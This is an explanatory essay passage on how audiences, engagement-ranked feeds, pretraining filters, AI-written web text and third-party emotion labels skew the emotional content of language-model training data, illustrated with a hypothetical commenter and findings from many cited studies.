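Being the only person to punish a wrongdoer is risky, so people would benefit from being angrier when others are angry too. *Perceived Shared Condemnation Intensifies Punitive Moral Emotions* (Konishi, Oe and colleagues, 2017) tested this idea with 102 students, who read about wrongs that had provoked low or moderate outrage in an earlier study. For some wrongs, the researchers told students that the vast majority of previous participants had considered the act "extremely bad", and for others that most had thought it "not terribly bad". Students reported more outrage when they believed that others condemned the act, even though the experimenter had told them not to conform.

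What others thought had a small effect on outrage. By the researchers' measure, it accounted for about 2% of the variation, while the seriousness of the wrong accounted for 33%. It had no significant effect on disgust or on empathy for the wrongdoer. Konishi and colleagues also asked 687 Japanese adults about a wrong they had recently witnessed. Participants' outrage correlated at 0.27 with the share of people they thought would condemn the wrong. That could be partly because serious wrongs produce both outrage and the expectation that others will condemn the act.

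The students may have changed their answers without changing their feelings. But if their feelings did change, that was not necessarily a mistake, since other people's condemnation is some evidence that an act is wrong. If Marta learned that several housing lawyers were appalled by the eviction, she would have a reason to take it more seriously. The extra five points in Jordan and Rand's experiments are harder to defend, because whether a rater had a chance to share is not evidence of how selfish the other player was.

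Guilt can also increase outrage. In *A cleansing fire* (Rothschild and Keefer, 2017), 267 Americans read an article that blamed climate change mainly on either American or Chinese consumers. Those who read that Americans were to blame were then more outraged at oil companies (5.09 compared with 4.53 on a seven-point scale). Expressing this outrage also seemed to relieve their guilt, which averaged 4.57 when measured before the outrage questions and 3.94 when measured afterwards. Guilt might have faded with time anyway, so in the next experiment some participants filled in an unrelated questionnaire instead of expressing outrage. In that experiment, the chance to express outrage restored people's sense of being moral. Marta's shame about her neighbour may likewise have added to her anger at the landlord.

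In this account, the audience that matters is oneself. Rothschild and Keefer note in The Conversation that people also express outrage online under pseudonyms, which a concern for reputation does not easily explain. *Rothschild* (2017), a Bowdoin College news item about the research, says that consciously faking anger to distract from one's own behaviour would defeat the purpose.

*Righteous or Self-Righteous Anger* (2018), by the same two researchers, found that guilt predicted greater outrage among people who scored low on one measure of sensitivity to injustice, but not among those who scored high. One of the researchers told PsyPost that guilt predicted outrage in liberals and conservatives alike, and warned readers against concluding that only their opponents' anger is false.

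People who worry about how others see them also tend to condemn more. Jordan and Rand found an association of 0.20 between general concern for reputation and outrage. In *Social threat indirectly increases moral condemnation via thwarting fundamental social needs*, moral disapproval correlated with social anxiety at 0.43 but did not correlate with loneliness. These are only correlations, but they fit poorly with the idea that audience-driven outrage comes mainly from confident people putting on a performance.

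### Grandstanding and honest signals

Philosophers use the term *moral grandstanding* for moral talk that people use to seek social status. *Moral grandstanding in public discourse* (Grubbs, Warmke and colleagues, 2019) reports six psychological studies of whether this status-seeking helps explain why public argument about morality is so hostile. The samples included two groups of undergraduates, of 361 and 356 people, and another group matched to the US population. Surveys can reasonably identify people who want admiration for their moral views, but they are much less useful for identifying people who fake those views. Someone who wants admiration may still believe what they say, and someone who is faking has good reason to deny it.

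Showing one's values to an audience can also be honest and useful. A job applicant who lists her real qualifications to impress an employer is still telling the truth. According to the philosophical paper *WTF?! Covid-19, indignation, and the internet*, people who express indignation reveal their commitments, which helps them form and keep bonds with others who share them. The paper also tries to explain why such displays often seem self-important. The trust game gives some support to the idea that these displays can be honest, since people who punished did return more money.

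But punishment in that game was informative only when players had no better way to show their character. People online may usually be in that position. Strangers can read Marta's comments but can't see whether she visits her neighbour, so condemning the landlord is one of the few ways she can show them what she is like. If the theory is right, people online should be especially ready to condemn, and readers should be especially ready to trust those who do.

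### How much of it is fake?

An audience can affect outrage in four ways. In the table, Marta's anger runs from 0 to 10, and the numbers are invented.

| Type of outrage | Anger she would feel reading alone | Anger she feels when posting | Anger her comment expresses |
|---|---|---|---|
| Faked | 0 | 0 | 8 |
| Exaggerated | 4 | 4 | 8 |
| Socially induced but felt | 4 | 8 | 8 |
| Suppressed | 8 | 8 | 2 |

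Only suppression has good evidence of being common. That evidence comes from Bagdon and colleagues' study and is about emotions in general; much less is known about suppressed outrage. In Jordan and Rand's experiments, the more deliberative people reported extra outrage but did not spend more on punishment. They may have held back an urge to punish or reasoned themselves out of having one. Brady and colleagues' second experiment suggests how suppression could become a habit, since a furious person in a calm network would also get more likes for sounding calm.

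People can fake outrage, as the participants who chose outraged tweets to earn a bonus showed, but none of these studies measured how often they do. Writers in Bagdon and colleagues' study seldom reported expressing more emotion than they had felt. This suggests that ordinary users rarely invent an emotion they don't feel at all, but the finding depends on writers admitting when they do, and people who run accounts for political or commercial ends are unlikely to volunteer for such a study.

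Exaggeration is probably more common than faking, but the evidence is indirect. Exaggeration could explain all of the extra outrage that Jordan and Rand found, and all of the increase that followed likes on Twitter. In *Moral outrage predicts the virality of petitions for change on social media*, Leach et al. (2025) found that petitions with more outrage tended to be shared more widely but, among petitions shared equally widely, tended to get fewer signatures. Some people may be sharing anger that isn't strong enough to make them act, although the people who share a petition may not be the ones who sign it. Readers also create some of the apparent exaggeration. In *Overperception of moral outrage in online social networks*, Brady, Luo and colleagues (2023) found that readers see more outrage in tweets than the people who wrote them report feeling.

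The evidence for socially induced outrage is stronger than the evidence for faking. People reported more outrage when they lacked a chance to share, when they heard that others condemned an act, and when they felt guilty, all in settings where they gained nothing by lying. The experimental effects were small, though, and all relied on self-report, so people may have exaggerated. If the feeling did change, asking Marta how angry she was when she posted would reveal no gap between her comment and her anger, even though her anger would come partly from her audience and her conscience as well as from what the landlord did.

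People may also exaggerate their outrage in one network and hold it back in another. These errors could cancel in the overall average and still distort every topic that people discuss more in one network than in the other. Evictions might seem to cause more outrage than wage theft only because tenants post where anger gets likes and underpaid workers post where it doesn't. Ranking algorithms can widen such differences because they affect how many people see a post, and therefore how many likes it can get.

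## How do platforms and data filters change which emotions reach a model?

Marta's comment reaches a language model only if she posts it, someone copies it into a dataset and no filter removes it. Social media feeds tend to promote anger, while AI developers' filters tend to remove it. Much of what a feed does to a post also doesn't show up in the data.

### Who posts

Research often finds that a tiny minority of very active users writes most political content on social media, while most users only read it, according to Iyer (2025) in *What a New Study Reveals About the 'Production-Consumption Gap' on Social Media*.

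Figures on hostile content are unusually complete for Reddit. In *Understanding Longitudinal Behaviors of Toxic Accounts on Reddit*, Kumar, Hancock and colleagues (2022) scored 18 months of English comments with Perspective, a Google tool that rates the toxicity of text from 0 to 1. They counted an account as abusive if at least one of its comments scored above 0.9 for severe toxicity. By this definition, 3.1% of accounts were abusive, and their toxic comments made up 0.8% of all content.

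Most of these accounts were not dedicated trolls. Only about 2.5% of their comments were toxic, and 71% of the toxic comments came from accounts that had posted just a handful of toxic comments. But these accounts wrote a third of all comments, about 600 per account, compared with about 40 for each of the others. Someone who comments fifteen times as often as other people has many more chances to write something vicious once. That person also has fifteen times the weight in a dataset of comments, whether or not they are usually hostile.

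In *Americans overestimate how many social media users post harmful content*, Lee, Neumann and colleagues (2025) surveyed 1,090 Americans, who guessed on average that more than 40% of Reddit accounts had posted a severely toxic comment, far more than actually had. Their guesses about volume were closer. In the first of the three surveys, they thought these accounts wrote 38% of all comments, and the true figure was 33%. Readers apparently notice how much such accounts write but not how few of them there are. A model trained on comments without usernames can't learn how few there are either.

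The size of this mistake depends on the definition of toxicity. When Lee and colleagues lowered the cut-off from 0.9 to 0.5, the share of accounts with at least one toxic comment rose to 33%, much closer to the public's guess. But Kumar and colleagues had checked samples by hand and found that, among accounts that never scored above 0.9, only 19% of the comments that passed the 0.5 cut-off were toxic. Many of the accounts in the 33% were therefore probably wrongly counted.

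Product reviews overrepresent strong feelings, both positive and negative. On sites such as Amazon, ratings often cluster at five stars, with a smaller cluster at one star and few in between. Hu, Pavlou and Zhang (2006), in *Can Online Reviews Reveal a Product's True Quality?*, asked a group of students to rate a music album whose reviews followed this pattern, and the students' ratings had a single peak. People with mild opinions of a product seldom review it. Developers have long used reviews to train programs that detect positive and negative text, so those programs have learned mostly from people with strong opinions.

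### What spreads

Ranking systems and sharing spread some posts further than others, an effect called *platform amplification*. Most large platforms rank posts by predicted engagement, meaning how likely a user is to like, share, reply to or linger over each one.

Milli, Carroll and colleagues (2023), in *Engagement, User Satisfaction, and the Amplification of Divisive Content on Social Media*, measured what Twitter's ranking algorithm promoted. In February 2023 they collected the first ten tweets the algorithm would have shown each of 806 users, along with the ten most recent tweets from accounts the user followed. Users then rated the emotions in each tweet without knowing which feed it came from. The algorithm's tweets expressed more anger than the chronological ones, by 0.47 standard deviations (a measure of how widely the chronological tweets varied). If the ratings followed a bell curve,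 the average tweet in the algorithm's feed would be angrier than 68% of those in the chronological feed. The algorithm's tweets were also more hostile to the other political side, by 0.24 standard deviations. Among political tweets alone, the difference in anger was 0.75 standard deviations.

These ratings are observer labels, and readers tend to overestimate outrage, but that bias would affect both feeds and largely cancel out in the comparison. GPT-4's labels showed a similar pattern. The users' own anger rose by 0.27 standard deviations overall and 0.37 for political tweets, less than the anger they saw.

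Users didn't particularly want the angrier political tweets that the algorithm chose. When Milli and colleagues asked them whether they wanted to see more tweets like each one, the algorithm's political tweets scored 0.18 standard deviations lower than those in the chronological feed. The researchers then built a third feed from the tweets each user said they wanted. It contained less anger, more happiness and less hostility than the algorithm's feed, but hostility fell almost entirely because there were fewer attacks on the user's own side. Attacks on the other side remained about as common.

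Epstein, Jahanbakhsh and colleagues (2026), in *Value misalignment in X's feed algorithm is a reflection of value tensions*, found a similar mismatch for values such as caring and tradition. They studied the feeds of 715 American users of X (formerly Twitter). Posts from accounts that users followed tended to express the values those users said they held (a correlation of 0.30), but the values the algorithm promoted had a slight negative correlation with users' stated values (−0.15). The algorithm demoted posts about caring and concern for others, and promoted posts about security, tradition and obeying rules.

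Replies may explain some of this. People mostly liked and reposted content that matched their values, but the posts they replied to showed little such match. Democrats even leaned slightly toward replying to posts that conflicted with their values. X's published code gave a predicted reply up to 27 times the weight of a predicted like. If Marta had replied to a landlord who defended the eviction, her condemnation could have helped his post spread. Epstein and colleagues have not tested this explanation experimentally, and their data on users' own engagement came from only 149 people.

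Stronger evidence comes from an experiment on Bluesky, a platform that lets outsiders build their own feeds. Northwestern University's *'Diversifying' social feeds cuts exposure to toxic content, preserves enjoyment* (2026) reports that researchers randomly assigned 2,000 users to different feeds for eight weeks around the 2024 US election. An engagement-based feed showed roughly 37% more outrage and political content than a chronological feed before the election and nearly 80% more after it. Kellogg Insight's *Can We Take the Doom Out of Scrolling?* (2026) gives a post-election increase of 57.3% for political posts, so the higher figure may apply to outrage. Another feed, which reduced the reach of extreme users and the most prolific posters, showed less toxic content than the engagement feed, and people enjoyed the platform more after the election.

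Ranking promotes entertainment as well as anger. *The political effects of X's feed algorithm* (Gauthier, Hodler and colleagues, 2026) found that in 2023 X's algorithm showed people 27% more posts from political activists and 21% more from entertainment accounts than a chronological feed did, but 58% fewer from news organisations. People who switched from the chronological feed to the algorithm also became more likely to follow conservative activists, whose posts would then appear in their chronological feeds too. Comparing the two feeds may therefore underestimate the algorithm's total effect.

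Feeds seem to change what people see much more than how they feel about the other side. Gauthier and colleagues found no effect on dislike of the opposing party. *The Prosocial Ranking Challenge* (Stray, Baker and colleagues, 2026) altered the Facebook, Reddit and X feeds of thousands of people for up to six months, for example by promoting posts that appeal to both parties. On a 100-point scale, the gap between people's warmth towards their own party and towards the other one shrank by only 1.5 points. An earlier experiment on X, which moved hostile political posts down people's feeds, found a change of 2.1 points.

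### What a crawl collects

Much of the text that models train on comes from Common Crawl, a non-profit that regularly publishes snapshots of the web. A crawler that visits a page saves its text once, however many people have read it. Developers then delete most duplicates, so hundreds of identical reposts of Marta's comment may be reduced to one. An engagement feed could therefore show people 80% more outrage without adding any outraged sentences to the crawl.

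Amplification can still affect the data if it changes what people write. Brady and colleagues' study of likes suggested that people may post more outrage when their audience rewards it. The engagement feed in the Bluesky experiment, however, had no significant effect on what participants posted, liked or shared. These results are compatible because the experiment changed what 2,000 people saw but not how the rest of the network responded to their posts. It tested whether people imitate an angrier feed over eight weeks, so it doesn't rule out that they learn from likes over several years.

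When a heated post becomes popular, people also write more text in response. Marta's comment attracted hundreds of replies, and a journalist might quote it in an article. Deleting duplicates would leave the replies and the article in the data because each has its own wording. Gauthier and colleagues found that posts in X's algorithmic feed had an average of 722 replies, compared with 145 in the chronological feed. The algorithm doesn't account for all of that difference, since some of those posts would have been popular under any ranking.

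Most of a web crawl is very different from a social media feed. In *The uneven rise of AI-generated web content*, Visokay, Pan and colleagues (2026) sorted the sites in Common Crawl by how many other well-connected sites link to them. The two least connected groups held about 70% of the pages with a reasonable amount of text. These groups included the sites of a Swedish rabbit breeder, a dog-walking service in Louisville and a German hair salon. Posts from large platforms often reach developers by other means, such as Reddit's 2024 agreements to license its content to Google and OpenAI.

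### Votes as a filter

Developers can also deliberately reintroduce popularity as a filter. To get better text than an average crawl provides, OpenAI trained GPT-2 (2019) on WebText, a dataset it built from pages that Reddit users had linked to. It kept a page only if the post with the link had at least 3 karma, Reddit's score of votes for and against. This low threshold favored pages that were at least somewhat popular, but viral pages got no extra weight, since a page whose link had 3 karma counted as much as one whose link had 30,000.

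More recent datasets use votes less directly. DataComp-LM, a 2024 project to compare ways of selecting training data, trained a small classifier to distinguish good text from ordinary web pages. Its examples of good text were popular posts from ExplainLikeImFive, a Reddit forum where people explain things in simple terms, and answers to instructions, mostly written by GPT-4. The project then kept roughly the top-scoring tenth of pages. Users of that forum upvote patient explanations, so a classifier trained on its popular posts will probably give calm text higher scores. Training on popular posts from a political forum could have had the opposite effect.

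This choice has had wide influence because developers reuse one another's data. OLMo 2, an open model described in early 2025, took most of its initial training text from DataComp-LM's filtered pages. Hugging Face's SmolLM3, released later that year, combined those pages with FineWeb-Edu, a dataset of text that a classifier selected as educational. An angry comment under a news story is unlikely to score well with either filter.

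Votes can even keep emotional text out. The developers of Dolma, the open dataset behind the first OLMo models, dropped Reddit comments with fewer than three votes, partly because they associated low scores with emotionally charged exchanges. They also dropped comments shorter than 500 characters, which would rule out Marta's comment of about 100. Kumar and colleagues analysed only comments of up to 300 characters, so Dolma's length rule would exclude every toxic comment they found.

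### What toxicity filters remove

Other filters look for offensive text directly. The simplest use a list of banned words. For C4, a widely used dataset based on a 2019 web crawl, Google's researchers discarded every page that contained any word on a public list of obscenities, so a single swear word in the comments could remove the whole page.

Classifiers such as Perspective score a whole passage, and developers must choose the cut-off score above which to remove it. Multiplying Kumar and colleagues' comment counts by the results of their hand checks gives rough estimates of what different cut-offs would remove from the abusive accounts.

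| Remove comments scoring above | Comments removed | Really toxic | Not toxic |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.5 | 64 million | 36 million | 28 million |
| 0.7 | 27 million | 18 million | 9 million |
| 0.8 | 14 million | 10 million | 4 million |
| 0.9 | 1.7 million | 1.3 million | 0.4 million |

A cut-off of 0.9 would miss nearly all the toxic comments that a cut-off of 0.5 catches, but the lower cut-off would also discard 28 million harmless comments. The errors would probably be worse in practice, because these estimates cover only accounts that had already written something clearly abusive. At a cut-off of 0.8, 72% of the comments flagged from those accounts were toxic, compared with 29% of those flagged from everyone else. Filters for training data usually process text without the writer's history, so they can't tell the two groups apart.

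Another problem is that the definition of toxicity has little to do with whether anger is fitting. When the researchers checked comments by hand, they used Google's definition, which covers rude, disrespectful or unreasonable comments that are likely to make someone leave a discussion. This may include a tenant's swearing at the landlord who locked her out, but not a landlord's polite explanation that sick tenants are a bad investment. The classifier also gave high scores to sexual comments that people on adult forums had invited, so Kumar and colleagues excluded those forums from their study.

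Filters also remove some groups' writing more than others'. *Documenting Large Webtext Corpora* (Dodge, Sap and colleagues, 2021) estimated that C4's word list removed 42% of documents in African American English and 32% of those in Hispanic-aligned English, but about 6% of those in White-aligned English. If those groups have more reason to be angry about evictions, for example, a filter will make evictions look less upsetting even if it doesn't select documents by topic.

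Longpre, Yauney and colleagues (2023), in *A Pretrainer's Guide to Training Data*, trained models on versions of the same data with different amounts of toxic text. Filtering out more of this text made the models produce less of it but also made them worse at recognising it. That trade-off is reasonable for a polite chatbot, but it matters for the inheritance claim because it means that some filters remove evidence about how people react when they are angriest.

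### Text written by AI

Language models write a growing share of the web, and that text records no one's reaction. Visokay and colleagues estimate that in August 2026 about 24% of pages in Common Crawl contained text that AI had written or edited, and that the share had been growing by about 8 percentage points a year since early 2025. The share ranged from 12% on the best-connected sites to 27% on the least connected.

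Other estimates differ, mainly because they count different things. In *How Much of the Internet Is Written With AI?*, Bestvater, Smith and colleagues (2026) found signs of AI authorship on 10% of English-language pages in July 2026. They reported what a single detector flagged, whereas Visokay and colleagues corrected for detector errors, including missed AI text, and excluded very short pages. Bestvater and colleagues put the share at over a third among pages published since ChatGPT's release, but that figure covers only pages with a publication date in their code, which the Pew Research Center says is 10% to 15% of pages. But Dolezal, Alam and colleagues (2026), in *The Impact of AI-Generated Text on the Internet*, used pages from the Internet Archive and found a similar share, 35%, among new websites by mid-2025.

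AI text is also more cheerful. Dolezal and colleagues gave AI-written or AI-assisted sites an average positive-sentiment score of 0.70, compared with 0.34 for other sites. Some of this difference may come from the kinds of pages people use AI for, such as advertising, which would probably be cheerful even without AI.

Petitions make a better test because people usually start them to complain. *Introducing AI to an Online Petition Platform Changed Outputs but not Outcomes* (2025) compared petitions from before and after a website added an AI writing tool. Positive sentiment rose modestly. The researchers scored sentences with a word-list program, which is adequate for detecting a change in vocabulary. A person who uses such a writing tool may be just as angry as before, even though their wording becomes more pleasant. For example, Marta might ask a chatbot to tidy up her comment, and it might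 replace "disgusted" with "deeply concerned".

Quality filters may increase the share of AI text in training data. DataComp-LM's classifier was trained partly on GPT-4's answers as examples of good writing, so it may favour pages in the same style. A model trained on those pages would then learn about human emotion partly from an older model's even-tempered writing.

### Which way the data lean

The effect depends on the dataset. A collection of the most popular posts from an engagement-based feed will almost certainly contain a larger share of anger, especially hostility between political groups, than people's posts as a whole. This applies to many studies of social media and to any emotion dataset built from trending posts.

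Filtered pretraining data, by contrast, probably contain less hostile anger than people post. Even on Reddit, clearly toxic comments made up less than 1% of the total before any filtering. Length rules and quality classifiers remove many more short, heated comments, and AI-generated text adds cheerful pages. The size of the shift is unknown because none of these studies scored the same text for emotion before and after each step. It is even harder to tell whether the filtered data contain more or less anger than people feel, since most readers never post.

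Feeds promote anger and filters remove it, but these effects are unlikely to cancel out because they apply to different kinds of anger. Feeds promote anger about politics, which can inspire long articles and thousands of replies. Filters remove anger based on its wording, especially short, crude outbursts. A columnist's attack on the housing minister therefore has a good chance of reaching a model, unlike an evicted tenant's post that contains swearing and received few votes.

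## What does an emotion label measure when someone else assigns it?

Most emotion labels come from readers rather than writers. *WRIME* (Kajiwara, Chu and colleagues, 2021) lists seven earlier emotion datasets, only one of which has labels from the writers themselves. If Marta's comment ends up in a dataset like the other six, a stranger will read her three sentences and choose a label within seconds. Even if the stranger reads carefully, the label records an impression of the comment, which can differ both from what Marta felt and from what she thinks she expressed.

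### What the instructions ask for

Demszky and colleagues told the *GoEmotions* raters to mark an emotion only if they were reasonably confident that the writer had expressed it, and to choose "neutral" if they weren't certain of any. A "neutral" label, which makes up 26% of all labels, can therefore mean either that the comment seemed unemotional or that the rater couldn't tell. This instruction also favours emotions that are obvious from the words. In the finished dataset, 83% of comments have a single label. Li and colleagues later asked people to label their own posts using the same list of emotions, and these writers chose two or more for 62% of the posts they didn't consider neutral. The texts were different, so the comparison is rough, but it suggests that raters who follow such instructions leave out secondary emotions.

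The annotation guide for *BRIGHTER* encourages more guessing by telling raters that they can often infer an emotion the text doesn't state. Its example is "An earthquake today killed hundreds of people in my home town." This is sensible, because people often report terrible news in flat language. But a rater who marks that sentence as sad is relying only on the knowledge that such a loss would make almost anyone sad. The label then partly measures how the rater thinks the event would make a person feel.

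Another example in the guide illustrates intense anger with a sentence about a man who knocks on a door and dies from a shotgun blast through it. The sentence has no angry words, and the narrator might be frightened, grieving or making the story up. The anger could be the killer's, or what a reader thinks the killing deserves.

Some texts in *BRIGHTER* don't express a real person's feelings. The Algerian Arabic part comes from a translated novel. Annotators made up most of the Hindi and Marathi sentences, on topics such as family, and ChatGPT wrote a few hundred more. Raters could label these texts as easily as the others, because the task only requires that a text give an impression of emotion.

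*BRIGHTER* describes its labels as what most people think the speaker might have felt, but its rule for combining raters' answers doesn't require a majority. Raters score each emotion from 0 to 3, and the dataset counts an emotion as present if at least two raters scored it above 0 and the average score is above 0.5. If two of five raters give Marta's comment a 2 for fear and the other three give it 0, the average is 4/5 = 0.8, so the comment gets the label "fear" although most raters saw none. The minority would be right about Marta, but the rule would produce the same label if they were wrong.

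*BRIGHTER* also checked how consistent its labels were by repeatedly splitting each text's raters into two random halves and comparing the results. The halves matched more than 60% of the time. This is a good check of whether new raters would produce similar labels, but it doesn't show whether the raters are right about what the writer felt, since people who share a misreading also agree with each other.

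Researchers have become more careful about how they describe such labels. In 2017, Mohammad and Bravo-Marquez ran a competition, the *WASSA-2017 Shared Task on Emotion Intensity*, to detect how intensely a tweet's writer "felt" anger, fear, joy or sadness. Readers produced the official scores by comparing tweets with one another. The best system's scores correlated with these at 0.75, which shows how well it predicted readers' rankings rather than how well it detected writers' feelings. Mohammad later helped create *BRIGHTER*, which uses the term "perceived emotions".

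### How often readers and authors choose the same emotions

Li and colleagues measured how well readers can recover an author's own emotion labels. They asked social media users in the United States for screenshots of 5 to 15 recent posts each, and collected 729 posts. The users labelled the emotions in their own posts, choosing from the 27 in *GoEmotions* plus "neutral". Six other people then labelled each post. Three matched the author's age group, gender and race, and three differed in at least two of these. Five language models, including GPT-4o and Claude 3.5 Sonnet, labelled the same screenshots. The researchers took a majority vote within each group and compared it with the author's labels.

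They scored the results with a measure called F1, which combines two others. Suppose that the authors of 100 posts mark fear in 10 of them, and that readers mark fear in 8, of which 4 are posts the authors also marked. Precision is the share of the readers' labels that are right, here 4/8 = 0.5. Recall is the share of the authors' labels that the readers found, here 4/10 = 0.4. F1 is

2 × precision × recall / (precision + recall) = 2 × 0.5 × 0.4 / 0.9 = 0.44.

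F1 is low if either precision or recall is low. A reader who marked fear in all 100 posts would have a recall of 1 but a precision of only 0.1, and so an F1 of 0.18. Li and colleagues calculated these scores for each emotion and then averaged them (the "macro" average), so a rare emotion such as grief counts as much as joy.

| Who labelled the posts | Precision | Recall | F1 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Readers who matched the author | 0.38 | 0.29 | 0.32 |
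| Readers who didn't match | 0.36 | 0.24 | 0.28 |
| Language models | 0.38 | 0.50 | 0.40 |

Each of these groups was wrong more often than right when it named an emotion. The models scored higher because they found many more of the authors' emotions. They weren't just marking more emotions at random, which would have lowered their precision. But they had their own bias against the neutral label, which authors gave to 6.3% of their posts and the models gave to only 0.1%. These models date from 2023 and 2024, so the results don't show whether newer ones recover the author's view or the typical reader's.

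With 28 categories, many mistakes are small, such as choosing "joy" when the author chose "excitement". Li and colleagues merged the categories into seven broad groups (joy, love, anger, surprise, fear, sadness and no emotion) and scored the answers again. F1 rose to 0.47 for matched readers, 0.45 for unmatched readers and 0.54 for the models. Confusion between similar emotions explains part of the mismatch, but a large part remains even with the broader groups.

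Readers who shared an author's age group, gender and race identified the author's emotions only slightly better than other readers did. When Li and colleagues scored readers individually, the average F1 was 0.30 for matched readers and 0.28 for unmatched ones. Majority votes suggested a larger benefit. For at least half of the posts, the unmatched readers' majority vote had no emotion in common with the author's labels, which was not true of the matched readers. Choosing raters who resemble the authors may be worthwhile, but it would fix only a small part of the problem. All 82 *GoEmotions* raters were English speakers from India, and they labelled comments from a site that Demszky and colleagues describe as leaning towards young men. Given Li and colleagues' results, this difference in background is probably not the main source of error.

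Missing context seems to matter more. Readers did well on posts that named the emotion or used a standard phrase for it, such as "thank you". They did badly on many Reddit posts, where they couldn't see the discussion the author was replying to, and on posts where the emotion came from the situation rather than the wording. One author introduced a pet dove called Toki, gave its species and added a smiley. The author labelled the post with love, excitement and optimism, but a reader who doesn't know how long the author had wanted a dove has little reason to choose optimism.

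Authors can also mislabel their own posts. Two of the researchers flagged 9.2% of the author labels because they couldn't reasonably connect them to the post. They kept these labels because an outsider can't tell whether a strange label is a mistake or an honest report of something the post didn't show. Any careless labels make the readers look less accurate than they were. The authors labelled each post only once, so we don't know how consistent their labels were. Even a perfect reader would therefore score below 1.

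Li and colleagues describe the writers' labels as a record of their "private states", but the writers labelled what their posts expressed. The study therefore compares a writer's reading of a post with strangers' readings of it. A stranger who missed Marta's unexpressed shame could still get a perfect score. Bagdon and colleagues found that people often leave emotions out of their posts, so readers would probably have scored even lower against what the writers felt.

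### Polite words and angry customers

A study of customer-service chats comes closer to the feeling itself. In *A Customer Journey in the Land of Oz*, Labat, Demeester and Hoste (2025) asked 179 Dutch speakers to play customers with a problem, for example with an airline or a phone company. The participants believed they were chatting with a computer program, but student workers typed the replies. The researchers told the students to steer each chat towards a good, neutral or bad mood, so some replies were deliberately rude or unhelpful. After 12 chats, each participant labelled the emotions in their own messages from the first chat. Three observers labelled the same 838 messages.

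Labat and colleagues used Krippendorff's alpha to measure agreement, where 1 is perfect agreement and 0 is the agreement expected by chance. Alpha was 0.61 among the observers but averaged only 0.21 between the observers and the participants.

The errors suggest that the observers relied heavily on conventional phrases. In 56% of the cases where an observer or the participant marked gratitude, only the observer did. People type "thank you" to end a chat whether or not they feel grateful. For "desire", which observers could infer from phrases such as "I want", the figure was 91%. By contrast, only the participant marked fear, relief and admiration in more than 70% of such cases. When participants reported relief, observers often chose gratitude instead. A customer who learns that her refund is on its way is more likely to write "thanks" to a chatbot than "I am relieved".

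The gap between 0.61 and 0.21 is probably somewhat inflated. Unlike the participants, the observers had training or experience with the categories. Two of the observers had also worked as operators in the chats, and the third was the paper's main author, so they may have shared assumptions that other readers wouldn't hold. The participants labelled their messages after about an hour and a half of further chats, by which time some would have forgotten how the first chat felt. They were also acting out invented problems, which limited how much they felt.

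### Observers' ratings of valence and activation

Raters who score emotions on a scale don't have to choose between words such as "relief" and "gratitude". In *What You Feel Is Not What They See*, El-Tawil, Sampath and Mower Provost (2026) tested whether models trained on observers' ratings of valence and activation can predict speakers' ratings of themselves. They trained models on either the recordings or the transcripts of short podcast segments, using part of a collection of about 150,000 that observers had rated. They then tested the models on two collections of speech with self-reports. MuSE has 273 unscripted monologues of about two minutes, and the speakers rated their emotions right after each one. IEMOCAP has acted conversations, and the actors rated themselves later while watching the recordings.

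The researchers scored the predictions with the concordance correlation coefficient. Like an ordinary correlation, it is 1 for a perfect match and about 0 for no relation, but it also penalises predictions that are too high, too low or too spread out. For two sets of ratings, it is

2 × covariance / (variance of the first + variance of the second + (difference in averages)²).

Suppose a speaker rates three of her monologues 2, 4 and 6 for valence, and a model predicts 4, 6 and 8. The ordinary correlation is 1, because the predictions rise in step with her ratings. The variance of each set and their covariance are all 2.67, and the averages differ by 2, so the concordance is 5.33 / (2.67 + 2.67 + 4) = 0.57. The model ranks the monologues correctly but rates each one 2 points more positive than she did.

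On the unscripted monologues, the model that used the audio recordings predicted observers' activation ratings fairly well, scoring 0.48, but scored only 0.03 on the speakers' own. None of the other models did much better on the speakers' activation ratings, including general-purpose language models without special training on this task. Valence was easier to predict, and the models that used transcripts scored just over 0.6 on observers' ratings and about 0.3 on the speakers' own.

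Most of this drop is not due to the models, because human observers did about as well. Concordance between the observers' ratings of the monologues and the speakers' own ratings was −0.04 for activation and 0.30 for valence, so training the models on more labels of the same kind would probably not help much. Listeners can hear that someone is talking fast and loudly, but apparently they can't infer much from that about how stirred up the person would report being.

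Agreement was much higher in the acted conversations, at 0.56 for activation and 0.78 for valence. El-Tawil and colleagues think this is because the actors rated themselves from recordings. Someone who watches a recording of herself sees and hears what an observer does, so she may partly be rating her performance. Actors also try to make emotions easy to recognise. These figures are therefore a poor guide to how well strangers can read people who aren't acting.

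The models did far better when speakers talked about something that mattered to them. El-Tawil and colleagues had a language model, gpt-oss-20B, score each text from 1 to 5 for how personally significant it was to the speaker. They also compared the same model's predictions of valence with the speakers' own ratings. The concordance was 0.8 for monologues scored 5 and 0.49 for those scored 4. It was 0.7 and 0.65 for the acted conversations. When texts scored 1 or 2, the predictions were close to useless on the monologues, and their concordance reached only about 0.25 on the acted conversations.

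If this result holds up, it supports the inheritance claim, because people's reactions to things they care about are presumably the most informative about value. But the speakers never said what was significant to them. A language model scored significance from their words, and the researchers checked only a random tenth of its scores, for obvious errors. The model might give high scores to texts that state feelings openly, and those feelings are easy to identify whether or not the subject matters to the speaker. High-scoring texts might also contain more extreme emotions, both good and bad, and a wider range of true values tends to raise the concordance. El-Tawil and colleagues found almost no correlation between significance and valence, but that doesn't rule out this explanation, because very happy and very unhappy texts would offset each other.

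### Which emotions readers miss

None of these studies settles whether observers overestimate or underestimate emotion. *WRIME* can help because it has writers' and readers' ratings of the same posts on the same scale. Kajiwara and colleagues had 50 people in Japan choose a total of 17,000 of their own past social media posts and rate how strongly they had felt each of eight emotions, from 0 to 3. Three readers then rated every post.

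The researchers call the writers' ratings "subjective" and the readers' "objective". *Performance Evaluation of Emotion Classification in Japanese Using RoBERTa and DeBERTa* (2025) still uses these names for a version of the dataset with 43,000 posts. But the "objective" ratings in the original dataset are the impressions of three women in their thirties and forties, who were paid on the assumption that they would spend ten seconds on each post.

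The average ratings below follow from the counts that Kajiwara and colleagues report.

| Emotion | Writers' average | Readers' average | Readers' as a share of writers' |
|---|---|---|---|
| Joy | 0.82 | 0.64 | 78% |
| Anticipation | 0.76 | 0.64 | 84% |
| Sadness | 0.69 | 0.49 | 71% |
| Surprise | 0.62 | 0.57 | 92% |
| Trust | 0.43 | 0.09 | 22% |
| Disgust | 0.38 | 0.37 | 97% |
| Fear | 0.37 | 0.34 | 92% |
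| Anger | 0.27 | 0.09 | 33% |

On average, the three readers rated all eight emotions lower than the writers did. The differences for surprise, disgust and fear were small, and one reader rated surprise and fear higher than the writers did, while another rated disgust higher. But all three readers rated anger and trust much lower than the writers did.

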